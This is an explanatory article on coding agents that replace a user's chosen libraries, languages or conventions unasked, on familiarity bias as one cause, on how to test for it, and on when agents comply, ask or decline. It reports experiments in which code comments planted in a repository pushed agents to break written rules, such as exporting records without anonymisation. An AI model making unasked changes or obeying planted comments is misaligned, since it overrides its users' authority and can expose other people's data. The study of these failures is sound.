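# When AI coding agents replace a user's tools and conventions with more familiar ones

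## What it means for a coding agent to override a user's choice

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. The user describes a feature or repair in ordinary language, but most requests leave many details open, so the agent also chooses which existing software to build on, how the new code will fit with the old, and sometimes which programming language to use. These choices sometimes conflict with ones the user has already made, as when the agent's code uses a different tool from the one the project uses.

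An agent commits an override when it departs from a local choice or a convention without being asked to. A local choice is a tool, library, language or pattern that the user has named or the project already uses. A convention is a project's rule or settled habit for how contributors write, test, document or submit code. One suspected cause of overrides is familiarity bias, a tendency to pick what was common in the training data beyond what the task or the user's situation warrants. A user can spot an override in a single session, but detecting familiarity bias takes many trials.

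### Libraries, repositories and agents

A library is ready-made code for a common job, such as drawing charts or fetching web pages, and a program loads it by name with an "import" line. A framework is also ready-made code, but it controls the program's overall flow and calls the pieces the programmer writes, so changing frameworks usually means rebuilding much of the program. A dependency is any outside library or service that a project's code relies on. Projects list their dependencies in a small file, which in Python is often `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`.

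Suppose an invented Python program collects weather readings from public websites, using a library called httpx to fetch the pages. A more common library, requests, does much the same job. PyPI Stats' *Best Python HTTP Clients & Networking Libraries* lists 608.6 million monthly downloads for requests in October 2026, against 307.7 million for httpx. Automated systems account for some of those downloads, so the figures are a rough guide to how many people use each library. According to the Requests project, more than four million repositories depend on requests. Work on httpx has slowed, and Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, is continuing it under the name *HTTPX2*.

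A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every change to its files. The people who manage it are its maintainers. People who want to change someone else's project send a pull request, which GitHub, the largest host of such projects, defines as a proposed change that the repository's collaborators accept or reject. Many maintainers now receive pull requests that agents wrote.

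A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools, instructions and files. In Anthropic's product, for instance, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from its own standing instructions, a list of tools, any project instructions, the name of the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that displays a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

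Apart from its training, the model has only the information in the prompt. If the agent never opens a file that mentions httpx, and nothing else in the prompt mentions it, the choice of library depends only on the model's training.

A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, puts some of that information in the prompt from the start. It is a text file in the project that gives coding agents standing instructions. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, whose sample file includes instructions as minor as "Single quotes, no semicolons". *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and sorted the instructions by type. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of the files and implementation details in 70.8%. The weather project's file might contain the line "Use httpx for all web requests."

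### Why common tools are more probable

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. Developers seldom disclose their training data, but it includes a great deal of public code. Suppose that, of the files in it that download a web page, 80% import requests and 20% import httpx. A model that had learned only this would give requests a probability of 0.8 at the import line. A setting called temperature (T) can then increase that probability. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 0.8 becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so requests would be even more common in the output than in the training data. The prompt can have the opposite effect, since a file full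 of httpx calls makes another httpx call much more probable. The agent's choice depends partly on which effect is stronger.

The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to start a program that extracts data from web pages. The prompt named no library, and every model used the requests library in all 100 of its responses. The team doubts that frequency explains everything, because the models wrote Python more often than its share of public code would predict. They suspect that the models' developers favour Python when selecting data or in later training. In two studies that did not test library choice, researchers could search the training data and found that exposure matters, though unevenly.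 *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used the fully open OLMo data and found that models' judgments of how popular things are track how often those things appear in it. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested small open code models on pairs of faulty and corrected lines. The models reproduced a faulty line more often when it had been in the training data, but exposure to the corrected line made them only marginally more likely to produce it.

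### How firmly the user has chosen

Whether an agent overrides a user's choice by writing `import requests` depends on how firmly the user had already settled on httpx.

| Strength of the choice | In the weather project | If the agent uses requests |
|---|---|---|
| Left open | The folder is empty and the request names no library | There is no local choice to override |
| Visible in the existing code | Five files import httpx and `pyproject.toml` lists it | The agent departs from a practice it had to infer |
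| Written in project documents | The context file has the line "Use httpx for all web requests" | The agent breaks a standing rule |
| Ordered in the request | The user types "add a retry, and keep using httpx" | The agent disobeys a direct instruction |

An open choice is a task where neither the user nor the existing code determines which technology to use. The agent may show familiarity bias in making that choice, and the user may dislike the result, but the agent has not overridden a user's choice.

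Choices that are visible only in code cause the most argument, because code is unclear evidence of what anyone intended. If four of the weather project's files import httpx and an old one still imports requests, the move to httpx may be obvious to the maintainer but not to a newcomer. Lock files can also mislead. Many projects keep one, which is an automatically generated list of every package the program installs, including packages that only other packages need. If requests appears only there, the project has not chosen it. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) leaves lock files out of its counts for this reason.

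A written rule spares the agent from guessing what the user wants, but an explicit instruction in the request normally outranks it. Under the AGENTS.md format, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence over more distant ones, and an explicit instruction from the user takes precedence over all of them. A user who types "use requests for this one" has therefore changed the choice for that task, even if the file specifies a different library.

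When a session grows long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may not survive this, whereas Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. An order the user gave at the start can therefore disappear from the prompt while a seemingly weaker line in the file remains. When investigating an override late in a session, it helps to check what the prompt still contained at that point.

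### Four forms of override

Suppose the user asks the agent to make the weather program try again when a download fails. The agent adds the retry but, in the same edit, also replaces the user's tool by changing every `httpx.get` to `requests.get`. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which models replaced the cloud service in the user's code with another without being asked. A reviewer could easily miss the change in the weather program because httpx took much of its layout from requests, as the HTTPX project acknowledges, so the edit touches only a few words. But it can still change how the program behaves. According to Pydantic, the features that httpx's design adds to requests include strict timeouts, which stop a program from waiting forever on a dead website, and asynchronous use, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a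 page.

The agent might instead leave the old code alone and import requests in a new file. The project then has two tools for one job, and its maintainers must keep both up to date. Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, from a November 2025 snapshot. Only 1.3% of them, and 2.8% of those in Python, added a dependency to the project's list, so this visible form of override cannot have been common in that sample. The override is harder to notice if another package has already installed requests, because the import then works without a change to the list.

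A count of imports cannot identify overrides without a record of what each project used before. In the same data, agents added import lines for requests in 125 of the Python pull requests and for httpx in 53. Some of those 125 pull requests may have gone to projects that had used requests for years, and others to projects that had no web library.

A third possibility is that the agent rewrites something the project already has, rather than bringing in a rival library. The weather project, for example, has a function, `fetch_page`, that wraps httpx and handles retries, but the agent writes its own version a few files away. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) suggests how this happens. Agents in the study wrote programs using libraries that other agents had designed, and the researchers hand-labelled 13,562 lines that the agents had rebuilt. Of these, 41% repeated functions that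 were in the library but hidden or broken. An agent that rebuilds a hidden function has failed to find the original. Rebuilding a broken function may be sensible, but the agent should tell the user about the fault.

Finally, the agent can keep httpx, reuse `fetch_page` and still break a convention. The project's contribution guide might require a test with every change, a particular format for pull request titles, or a single shared connection to each website. An agent that opens a new connection in every function would break the last rule while still using httpx, so checking only the imports would not reveal the problem.

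### The three-part test

Three findings, taken in order, separate an override from an ordinary choice and familiarity bias from other kinds of override:

1. A local choice was visible to the agent.
2. The agent departed from it unasked.
3. The departure follows popularity, so that it shrinks or reverses when the user's tool is the popular one.

The first two establish an override. Only the third shows familiarity bias.

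A choice counts as visible if it was in the prompt, or in a file that the agent could open and a careful newcomer would have opened, such as the file under repair, the dependency list, or the context file. A preference that exists only in a maintainer's head does not count. It also helps to check the session log and record whether the agent opened the file, because an agent that never looked needs a different remedy from one that read `import httpx` and wrote `import requests` anyway.

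"Unasked" excludes changes the user invited, whether by name ("move this to requests") or in general ("use whatever you think best"). An unasked change is still an override even if the agent had a good reason for it. For example, if httpx could not do the job and the agent switched without telling the user, that is an override, though possibly a defensible one. An agent that keeps httpx and remarks that requests would be simpler has not overridden the user's choice.

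The third part requires comparing two copies of the weather project that differ only in their web library, one built on httpx and the other on requests. The agent does the same task many times in each copy. *a* is the share of runs in which it switches the httpx copy to requests, and *b* is the share in which it switches the requests copy to httpx. If the agent has a familiarity bias, *a* should be larger than *b*. The percentages below are invented.

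| httpx copy switched to requests (*a*) | requests copy switched to httpx (*b*) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | Switches run towards the common library, as familiarity bias predicts |
| 30% | 30% | The agent swaps libraries readily in both directions, so popularity does not explain it |
| 2% | 30% | Switches run towards the less common library, perhaps because it is newer |

A tester who ran only the httpx copy would see 30% in the first two rows and could not tell them apart.

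One pair of libraries is too few, because requests and httpx differ in more than popularity and the task may suit one of them better. A sound comparison uses many pairs, and tasks that both tools handle equally well. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) made a controlled comparison of this kind outside programming, varying multiple-choice questions to separate popularity from a model's general ability. The bias towards popular answers stayed strong in the Qwen2.5 family across a 64-fold range of model sizes, even as accuracy rose. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously for code, but the study did not measure coding agents, and the choices and stakes in code are different.

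An agent's unrequested switch from httpx to httpx2 would pass the first two parts and fail the third. According to Pydantic's *Migrating from HTTPX*, httpx2 has the same public functions as the httpx version it grew from, and switching takes little more than a change of name. In a project that plainly uses httpx, the switch would override a local choice, even if it helped the user. But the agent would be moving from a well-known library to a newer and rarer one, and familiarity bias would lead to the opposite. A result like the one in the table's first row is also not enough to establish the cause, since other influences, such as a harness whose instructions mention requests, can produce the same lopsided pattern.

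## What an agent should do when it would have chosen differently

An agent that changes `httpx.get` to `requests.get` unasked has overridden the user, but that alone does not show that the change was wrong. Before running any trials, a tester has to decide what the agent should do, because almost any switch can look sensible afterwards. The natural candidate is deference, where the agent follows the user's choice even if it would have chosen differently, but is free to say so. Deference has drawbacks, though, and in some situations the agent should stop and ask, or refuse.

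### Arguments for the familiar tool and for the user's

One argument for using the familiar tool is that the agent may write better code with it. Models tend to do better in popular programming languages than in rare ones, and if the same holds for libraries, a user who insists on httpx may get retry code with more bugs than if the agent had used requests. Popular tools also have more tutorials and answered questions, which help whoever repairs the code later, and a maintainer who needs to hire will find more programmers who already know the library. A user who picked httpx on a whim might welcome the switch.

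But the user has authority over the project and has to live with the result. Consistency also matters, because a second web library means a second set of error messages to learn. The agent also sees little of the project's history. The maintainer may have moved to httpx because the program has to fetch forty slow weather sites at once, or because a colleague's program shares the code. If nobody wrote the reason down, the agent can't tell from the project's files whether there was one.

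An agent can accept much of the case for the familiar tool and still defer to the user's choice. Better documentation and easier hiring are reasons to start a project with `requests`, or to move the whole project to it. They don't justify changing the library in one file while adding a retry, because that leaves the project with two libraries and few of the benefits of either.

Reliability is a stronger argument for switching. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent writes a correct retry 95% of the time with requests and 85% of the time with httpx. Keeping httpx then means ten fewer correct attempts in every hundred, and a user who only wants a working program might prefer the switch. But the user can weigh that difference against the reasons for httpx only if the agent mentions it. The two sides also disagree when the agent has information that the user lacked, such as a security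 flaw that became public after the user chose the library. That is a strong reason to tell the user but a weaker reason to act without asking, since the user may already have dealt with the flaw in a way the files don't show.

### What developers ask for

Developers mostly instruct agents to defer. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of rules, one per project, that engineers at a global technology company had written for a coding agent. The files held roughly 1,300 rules, which the team sorted into 15 desired behaviours. In one rule, engineers told the agent to follow the patterns and names in the code it was editing, and added that this "takes precedence over general style guides". Another rule required it to look for existing helper functions before writing its own. The engineers also wanted agents to stay within the request, to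 learn the project's core technologies before acting, and to ask when unsure.

Some of the rules conflict. Several projects had rules against unrelated changes, yet the files also included the "Boy Scout Rule", which says programmers should leave code cleaner than they found it. In the weather project, an agent following that rule might convert the one old file that still uses requests, while an agent avoiding unrelated changes would leave it alone. The sample also comes from a single company in July 2025, and people tend to write rules about whatever has annoyed them. Dong and colleagues found signs that expectations vary with the type of work, so an engineer building a quick prototype may care much less about which library the agent uses.

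*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026, had similar findings. Developers reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. More than half said they would grant agents more autonomy if the agents' actions were bounded, observable or reversible. The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample. The amount of autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of task, so an agent that follows a single rule about when to ask will ask too often for some users and too rarely for others.

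The survey also shows why a permission prompt is a poor way to ask about a library. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. If an agent requests permission to run `pip install requests`, a user may approve the command without realising it is the first step in replacing httpx. It is more useful for the agent to ask about the choice directly: "The project uses httpx. Do you want to change to requests?"

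Developers also want to adjust these defaults themselves. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 50% of respondents rated the ability to customise an assistant's behaviour as "somewhat important" and 30% as "extremely important". They wanted to customise coding style and naming conventions, among other things.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI intend

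In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. In their account, being helpful includes meeting standards that a user expects but doesn't state. For example, someone who asks for help with a program would not expect Claude to start "switching to a different coding language". They mention only languages, but the same reasoning covers a web library that a project already uses.

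A second passage covers open disagreement. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user's way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. Askell and colleagues also address instructions given without a reason, though for businesses that build products on Claude rather than for individual users. Like a new employee, Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instruction could be.

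OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, takes a similar position on different grounds. Since October 29, 2026, it has been based on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Spec does not let an agent use that judgment to replace httpx for the user's own good. It warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment", in a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may raise a consequence the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision.

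In March 2026, OpenAI argued in *our approach to the model spec* that models should follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. A dispute over web libraries is much smaller, but a model that overrode users on such matters would likewise impose one view of good software on millions of projects.

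According to Mowshowitz, the October revision also lets users explicitly override the rule that models should control and communicate side effects, which they could not do before. A user may therefore let an agent rework whatever it likes, but without that permission, an unannounced change of library still breaks the rule. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

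### When an instruction conflicts with security or privacy

Agents also override instructions for reasons that have little to do with familiarity. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (March 2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave agents a written rule that favoured one value over another and measured how often the agents broke it. They put the rule in an AGENTS.md file, which the open-source harness OpenCode copied into the model's standing instructions. Each run had 12 coding requests in random order, with ten runs for each combination of model and condition. The models, all released in 2025, were GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

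The experiment covered three pairs of values:

- For usefulness against privacy, the rule required the agent to export user records with the names left in, using the setting `anonymize=False`.
- For convenience against security, the agent had to write passwords for service accounts directly into the code.
- For efficiency against security, it had to skip a repeated check of the user's login.

The team also tested the reverse of each rule, so the instruction sometimes protected privacy or security. In half of the conditions, they added code comments with arguments against the rule. Some read like a tip from a colleague, and others like a notice that outside auditors had found a critical violation.

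GPT-5 mini never broke the rule on exporting raw records when the code contained no such comments, and broke it almost every time when it did. With hostile comments in the code, its violations of the efficiency rule rose over successive requests and reached 100% by the ninth. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule without pressure, but did so more often when comments appealed to privacy, or to security over convenience. Both models almost always kept rules that protected privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest violations, by contrast, were of privacy rules, when comments argued that the data would be more useful with personal details included. In its messages to the user, it openly described the export as lacking anonymisation.

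These overrides have a different cause from familiarity bias. The function with the `anonymize` setting was part of the experiment's own code, so it had no popular alternative in public code. Whether the agents broke the rule depended on which value it opposed and on the arguments in the comments. In the weather project, a comment warning that either httpx or requests leaks passwords might push an agent towards the other library. A tester can separate the effect of the warning from that of popularity by moving the warning from one library to the other. If the agent switches away from whichever library has the warning, popularity is not the main cause. Leaving security out of a test of familiarity is simpler still, because a popular library may also have a reputation for being safer.

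An agent can sometimes justify overriding a user's rule for the sake of security, but seldom for the sake of a more common library. However, Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with permission to change the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions found in documents and tool results as information rather than as commands. On that view, an agent that reads an alarming comment should check it or report it, and keep following the written rule until the user changes it.

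The results are weak evidence about ordinary disputes over style or libraries. The codebases were small, the researchers designed each task to force a choice between two options, and they did not test pairs such as readability against performance. They also excluded outright refusals from the count, so the violations were cases in which the agent wrote the version the rule forbade when it could have declined or asked.

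### Choosing between complying, telling, asking and declining

An agent that would have chosen differently has four acceptable responses, and a silent switch is not one of them.

| Response | When it fits | In the weather project |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The local choice is clear and the objection is a matter of taste | The agent writes the retry with httpx and makes no comment |
| Comply and say so | The choice is clear, but the user may be missing a relevant fact | The agent writes the retry with httpx and mentions that work on the library has slowed |
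| Ask first | The evidence conflicts, or a mistake would be costly or hard to undo | Half the files use each library and the user wants them all to match |
| Decline | Compliance would cause serious harm, and the user insists after hearing the objection | The user wants to hide a dangerous flaw from people who will install the program |

The more explicit the user's choice is, the less room the agent has to interpret it. A direct order leaves almost none. When the agent is inferring the choice from a pattern in old code, it can look for further evidence in the dependency list or the project's history before it interrupts anyone.

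An agent can raise its objection after acting if the action is easy to reverse, but otherwise has to raise it first. A user can undo an edit to one file in seconds. The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists sending an email and deleting a file among actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and asks for extra care with them. Publishing a new release of a library is also hard to reverse, since other people's programs may start to depend on it within hours.

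An agent can roughly calculate whether a question is worth the interruption. It should ask when the chance that it has misread what the user wants, multiplied by the minutes it would take to undo the mistake, is greater than the minutes the question would take from the user. With a 5% chance of error and an hour's work to undo a change across twenty files, the expected loss is three minutes, so a one-minute question is worthwhile. If the mistake would take two minutes to fix, the same 5% chance gives an expected loss of six seconds, and the agent should carry on. The calculation doesn't work when nobody can undo the damage or when it falls on someone other than the user. In those cases, even a small chance of error justifies a question.

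Whether the user's answer is final depends on how much harm following it would do. For most software choices it is final, even if the agent had a good objection. When compliance would seriously hurt other people, the agent can refuse that part of the work, but it should say which part it left out and finish the rest. If it instead writes something safer and presents it as what the user ordered, it overrides the user and hides that it did so.

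Many agents now run unattended, such as when a maintainer assigns a task overnight. An agent that cannot ask should keep the project's existing choice and put its objection in the pull request description. If following that choice would require doing something harmful or irreversible, the agent should skip that step and explain why.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a project uses httpx throughout, and the user types "add a retry". The library is unfashionable but does the job, and the user can easily undo the edit, so the agent should write the retry with httpx. It could add one sentence saying that Pydantic is continuing the library under a new name, since the user might plan around that, but repeating this in every session would be nagging. If the agent is less reliable with httpx, it should read the library's documentation and test the retry.

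A deprecated function still works, but its maintainers advise against using it and may remove it later. Python's developers deprecated `datetime.utcnow()`, which returns the current time, in version 3.12. Suppose the weather program uses it to stamp every reading, and the user wants failed downloads stamped too. The recommended replacement, `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, attaches a time zone, and Python raises an error when a program sorts times that have a zone together with times that don't. An agent that used the replacement only in its new line could therefore crash the program. The agent should use the old function, tell the user that it is deprecated, and offer to convert every use together. If the user is about to move to a version of Python that lacks the function, the agent should ask about the conversion before adding another use.

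An agent may also make the opposite mistake and insert `utcnow()` into a project that has already switched to the replacement, because old functions have had longer to accumulate in public code and are more familiar to it. The user's convention is then also the recommended one, so the agent has no good reason to depart from it.

**A pinned version with a known security flaw.** Pinning a dependency fixes its exact version in the project's list, so that an update cannot change the program's behaviour unexpectedly. Suppose the weather project pins a version of httpx, and someone later publishes a security flaw in that version. The pin is explicit, and there may be a reason for it that the files do not record. For example, a newer version might break the connection to one weather site. If the user wants only a retry, the agent should write the retry, leave the pin alone, and put the flaw at the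 top of its report with the version that fixes it. It should take the details from a published security advisory, since a comment in the code could be wrong or planted.

The answer can change with the task. Suppose the user wants to let strangers submit web addresses for the program to fetch, and the flaw lets a malicious address expose private data. The feature would create a new danger, so the agent should recommend the upgrade and ask before building the feature. If the user replies that the program will run only on a private test machine, that is a good reason to proceed. If the user intends to put the feature online anyway and expose other people's data, the agent should decline to build it and say so plainly, but still leave the pin for the user to change.

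## Testing what a model picks when the choice is left open

To find out which tools a model prefers, a tester can give it an open choice many times and count what it picks. Suppose the weather project is still an empty folder and the user types "write a program that downloads today's temperatures". If the model imports the `requests` library in 97 of 100 attempts, neither the user nor any existing code can explain that preference. Researchers have run such tests on bare models and on complete coding agents, and the published figures depend a good deal on how they counted.

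### Setting up the test

The prompt has to describe the job without naming a tool, but ready-made task descriptions often name one. Twist and colleagues, who found that all eight models they tested used the requests library for web scraping, took their library tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks. They dropped any task whose description named an external library used in its reference solution, which left 525. They gave the model each prompt in a fresh session with no standing instructions.

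Testing a coding agent takes more preparation, because its harness may load files and settings from the tester's computer. In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) gave 23 models three small tasks in TypeScript, using five harnesses. Claude Code loaded his email and calendar connections by default, so he started every run in an empty folder, with a home directory that held only the login. He also checked the session records to see which model had answered, since the name in a harness's menu can be wrong. When an agent asked a question before starting, he always replied, "Choose whatever you think is best and build it." A fixed reply keeps the runs comparable, but the tester should still record how often each model asks.

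A single response is little evidence of a habit. When all *n* responses contain the same choice, the lower end of the 95% Wilson score interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a percentage, is *n* / (*n* + 3.84). Three matching choices are therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 44%, and 100 with a rate as low as 96%. Repeats are needed even at temperature zero, where GPT-4o-mini began a web server in JavaScript in 73% of Twist and colleagues' runs and in Python in 27%. A tester also needs many tasks, because repeats of one prompt cover only one task.

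To find the libraries in a response, the team searched the code for lines of the form `import x` or `from x import y`. This search can also pick up a project's own files. The team's list of libraries for a database project includes `models`, which appears in 96% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses, and `db`. Both are almost certainly names for the project's own files. A tester should remove such names, along with modules that come with Python, and check a sample by hand.

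Imports show which libraries a model used, but not whether the task needed them. To check that, the tester can compare the response with a reference solution, a program known to do the job. If the reference works without a certain library, the task didn't need it. But a solution that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse.

### How often models add NumPy without needing it

Twist and colleagues collected three responses per model for each of the 525 tasks. Every model's three most-used Python libraries were NumPy (for fast arithmetic on large sets of numbers), pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts). The reference solutions also rely mostly on these three, so the ranking alone is not evidence of bias. But the models also imported NumPy in many tasks where the reference solution did not, in "up to 45% of cases" according to the paper.

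That percentage is a share of the tasks in which a model imported NumPy, not of all tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported NumPy in 340 tasks, and the reference lacked it in 152 of them (45%). Those 152 are 29% of all 525 tasks. The paper also gives a figure of 192 out of 305, where 305 is the number of tasks whose reference lacks NumPy. No single model reached 192, so this count apparently includes a task if any of the eight models imported NumPy.

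| Model | Tasks with NumPy | Of these, reference lacks it | Share of the model's NumPy tasks | Share of the 305 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 340 | 152 | 45% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 371 | 165 | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 206 | 76 | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 238 | 83 | 35% | 27% |
| All eight together | – | 192 | – | 63% |

All these figures count a task if even one of a model's three responses imports NumPy. If a model added NumPy needlessly in 20% of responses, and the responses were independent, it would do so at least once in 49% of tasks (1 − 0.8³). A user who asks only once would therefore get an unneeded import less often than the last column suggests.

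Another concern is the wording of the prompts, which all ended with "Choose, import and use at least one external library" to keep the experiment on library selection. In one task, the model had to make lists of random integers and calculate their means. Python's own modules can do this, but the prompt required the model to import an external library anyway. The team repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with different wording. Making the external library optional, or not mentioning it, hardly changed how often the two models used the common libraries. Usage fell clearly only when the prompt told them to stick to Python's standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary. The original instruction therefore doesn't explain those two models' frequent use of NumPy, but nobody repeated the check on the other six.

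The models did not overuse every popular library, either. They imported requests in only two to five tasks where the reference lacked it, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in four to seven. NumPy is useful for small calculations, and pandas installs it anyway, so an extra import often has little downside. A habit of using numerical tools fits these results better than a general preference for the most downloaded libraries.

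Twist and colleagues also saw a lack of diversity in how many libraries each model used. The totals ranged from 32 to 39, while more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions used only 34 libraries in total, so the tasks left little room for variety.

### Established libraries and faster-growing rivals

The team next asked each model to start five kinds of Python project: a database, a neural network, a distributed computing program, a web scraper and a web server. They collected 100 responses per model for each kind. Using these and the BigCodeBench tasks, they looked for libraries that the models neglected even though those libraries were gaining GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to projects) faster than the ones the models used most.

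| Job | Usual choice | Faster-growing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tables of data | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
| Drawing charts | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Starting a web server | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% |
| Spreading work over several computers | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16%; Celery, 0.4% |

The first three rows look like familiarity bias, since the models favoured the older tool in each. The last row fits less well, because the models almost never chose Celery, which is older than Dask (2009 versus 2015) and has more stars. Stars are also a rough measure, as the team acknowledges, because they reflect interest rather than use.

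Pooling the models hides large differences between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while five of the eight models never chose FastAPI. For neural networks, Sonnet always used PyTorch, Mistral-7B always used Keras, and most of the others preferred TensorFlow.

### Python where other languages run faster

In a second experiment, the team drew tasks from six existing collections and removed any that named a programming language, so the models could choose. The models answered 90% to 97% of the remaining tasks in Python. The exception was AixBench, whose tasks come from comments in Java programs and can contain traces of Java without naming it. There, both Claude models used Java for more tasks than Python.

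A harder test used five projects for which the team considered Python a poor choice:

- a web server for many simultaneous requests
- an application with a graphical interface for several operating systems
- a trading platform with very short delays
- a library for running tasks in parallel
- a command-line tool for system-level programming

Compiled languages such as C++ and Rust generally run faster and give the programmer more control over memory. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and Rust did not appear in any of the 4,000 responses.

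The 58% counts each model at most once per project, so it is not the share of programs written in Python. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini wrote Python in all 100 responses and Mistral-7B in 53, but each adds one to the 23. The result also varies by project. Seven of the eight models mostly used Python for the trading platform, whereas five mostly used JavaScript for the web server. The prompts asked only for "the initial code", and those for the graphical application and the system tool did not mention speed, so a developer might reasonably write a first version of either in Python.

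Six of these eight models came out in 2024 and the other two earlier, so none is close to current. The preference seems to persist in newer models. Schipper specified TypeScript for his tests in September and October 2026 because his first Gemini run without a fixed language had produced Python. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* studied five recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and found that agents got around an unfamiliar target language by writing a prototype in Python. A tester who reads only the finished program would miss this. Neither result gives a rate to compare with the 58%.

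### What models recommend and what they write

A model might write Python because it rates Python best for the job, or it might default to Python without comparing alternatives. To tell which, Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages or libraries for each project, then compared the rankings with how often each language or library appeared in the code.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. The rankings agree on a pair of items if they put the two in the same order. τ is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

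Suppose a model recommends Rust, C++, Go and Python, in that order, but its code uses Python most, then C++, Go and Rust. Four languages make six pairs. Only C++ and Go keep their order, and the other five pairs are reversed, so Kendall's τ = (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. Two random rankings of four items match perfectly or are exact opposites in 2 cases out of 24, or 8%, so even perfect agreement or complete reversal would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

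Twist and colleagues used τ_b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties, and placed all unused languages joint last. This can overstate how well a model's code matches its recommendations. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini's recommendations covered 12 languages, with Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth. In its code, JavaScript appeared in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. The nine unused languages tie, leaving 30 of the 66 pairs to compare. Of these, 22 agree and 8 disagree, so τ_b = (22 − 8) / √(66 × 30), or about 0.31. The score is positive even though the model hardly ever used its first recommendation, because most of the pairs compare a language it used with one it never used.

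For libraries, 9 of the 40 correlations were statistically significant, with values from 0.41 to 0.73, but none was significant for languages. The language a model recommended first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first and Python fifth, but then wrote Python every time.

The models evidently had information about better-suited languages that they did not apply when writing code. In a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, the team tested three additions to the prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step, double-check its choice of language, or rank the languages before starting. The top-ranked language then became the most used in 23 of 30 cases. With the ranking request, GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in C++ in all 100 responses. Rust, previously absent, appeared in 61% of its parallel-processing libraries.

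The remedy didn't always work. Qwen-2.5-Coder ranked C# first for the graphical application but still used Dart in 89% of responses. Some of the improvement may also come from consistency rather than better judgment, because a ranking already in the response makes matching code more probable. Asking a model which library it would use is a poor way to predict which one it will import, so testers are better off looking at the code it writes.

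### What Claude Code picks in a new project

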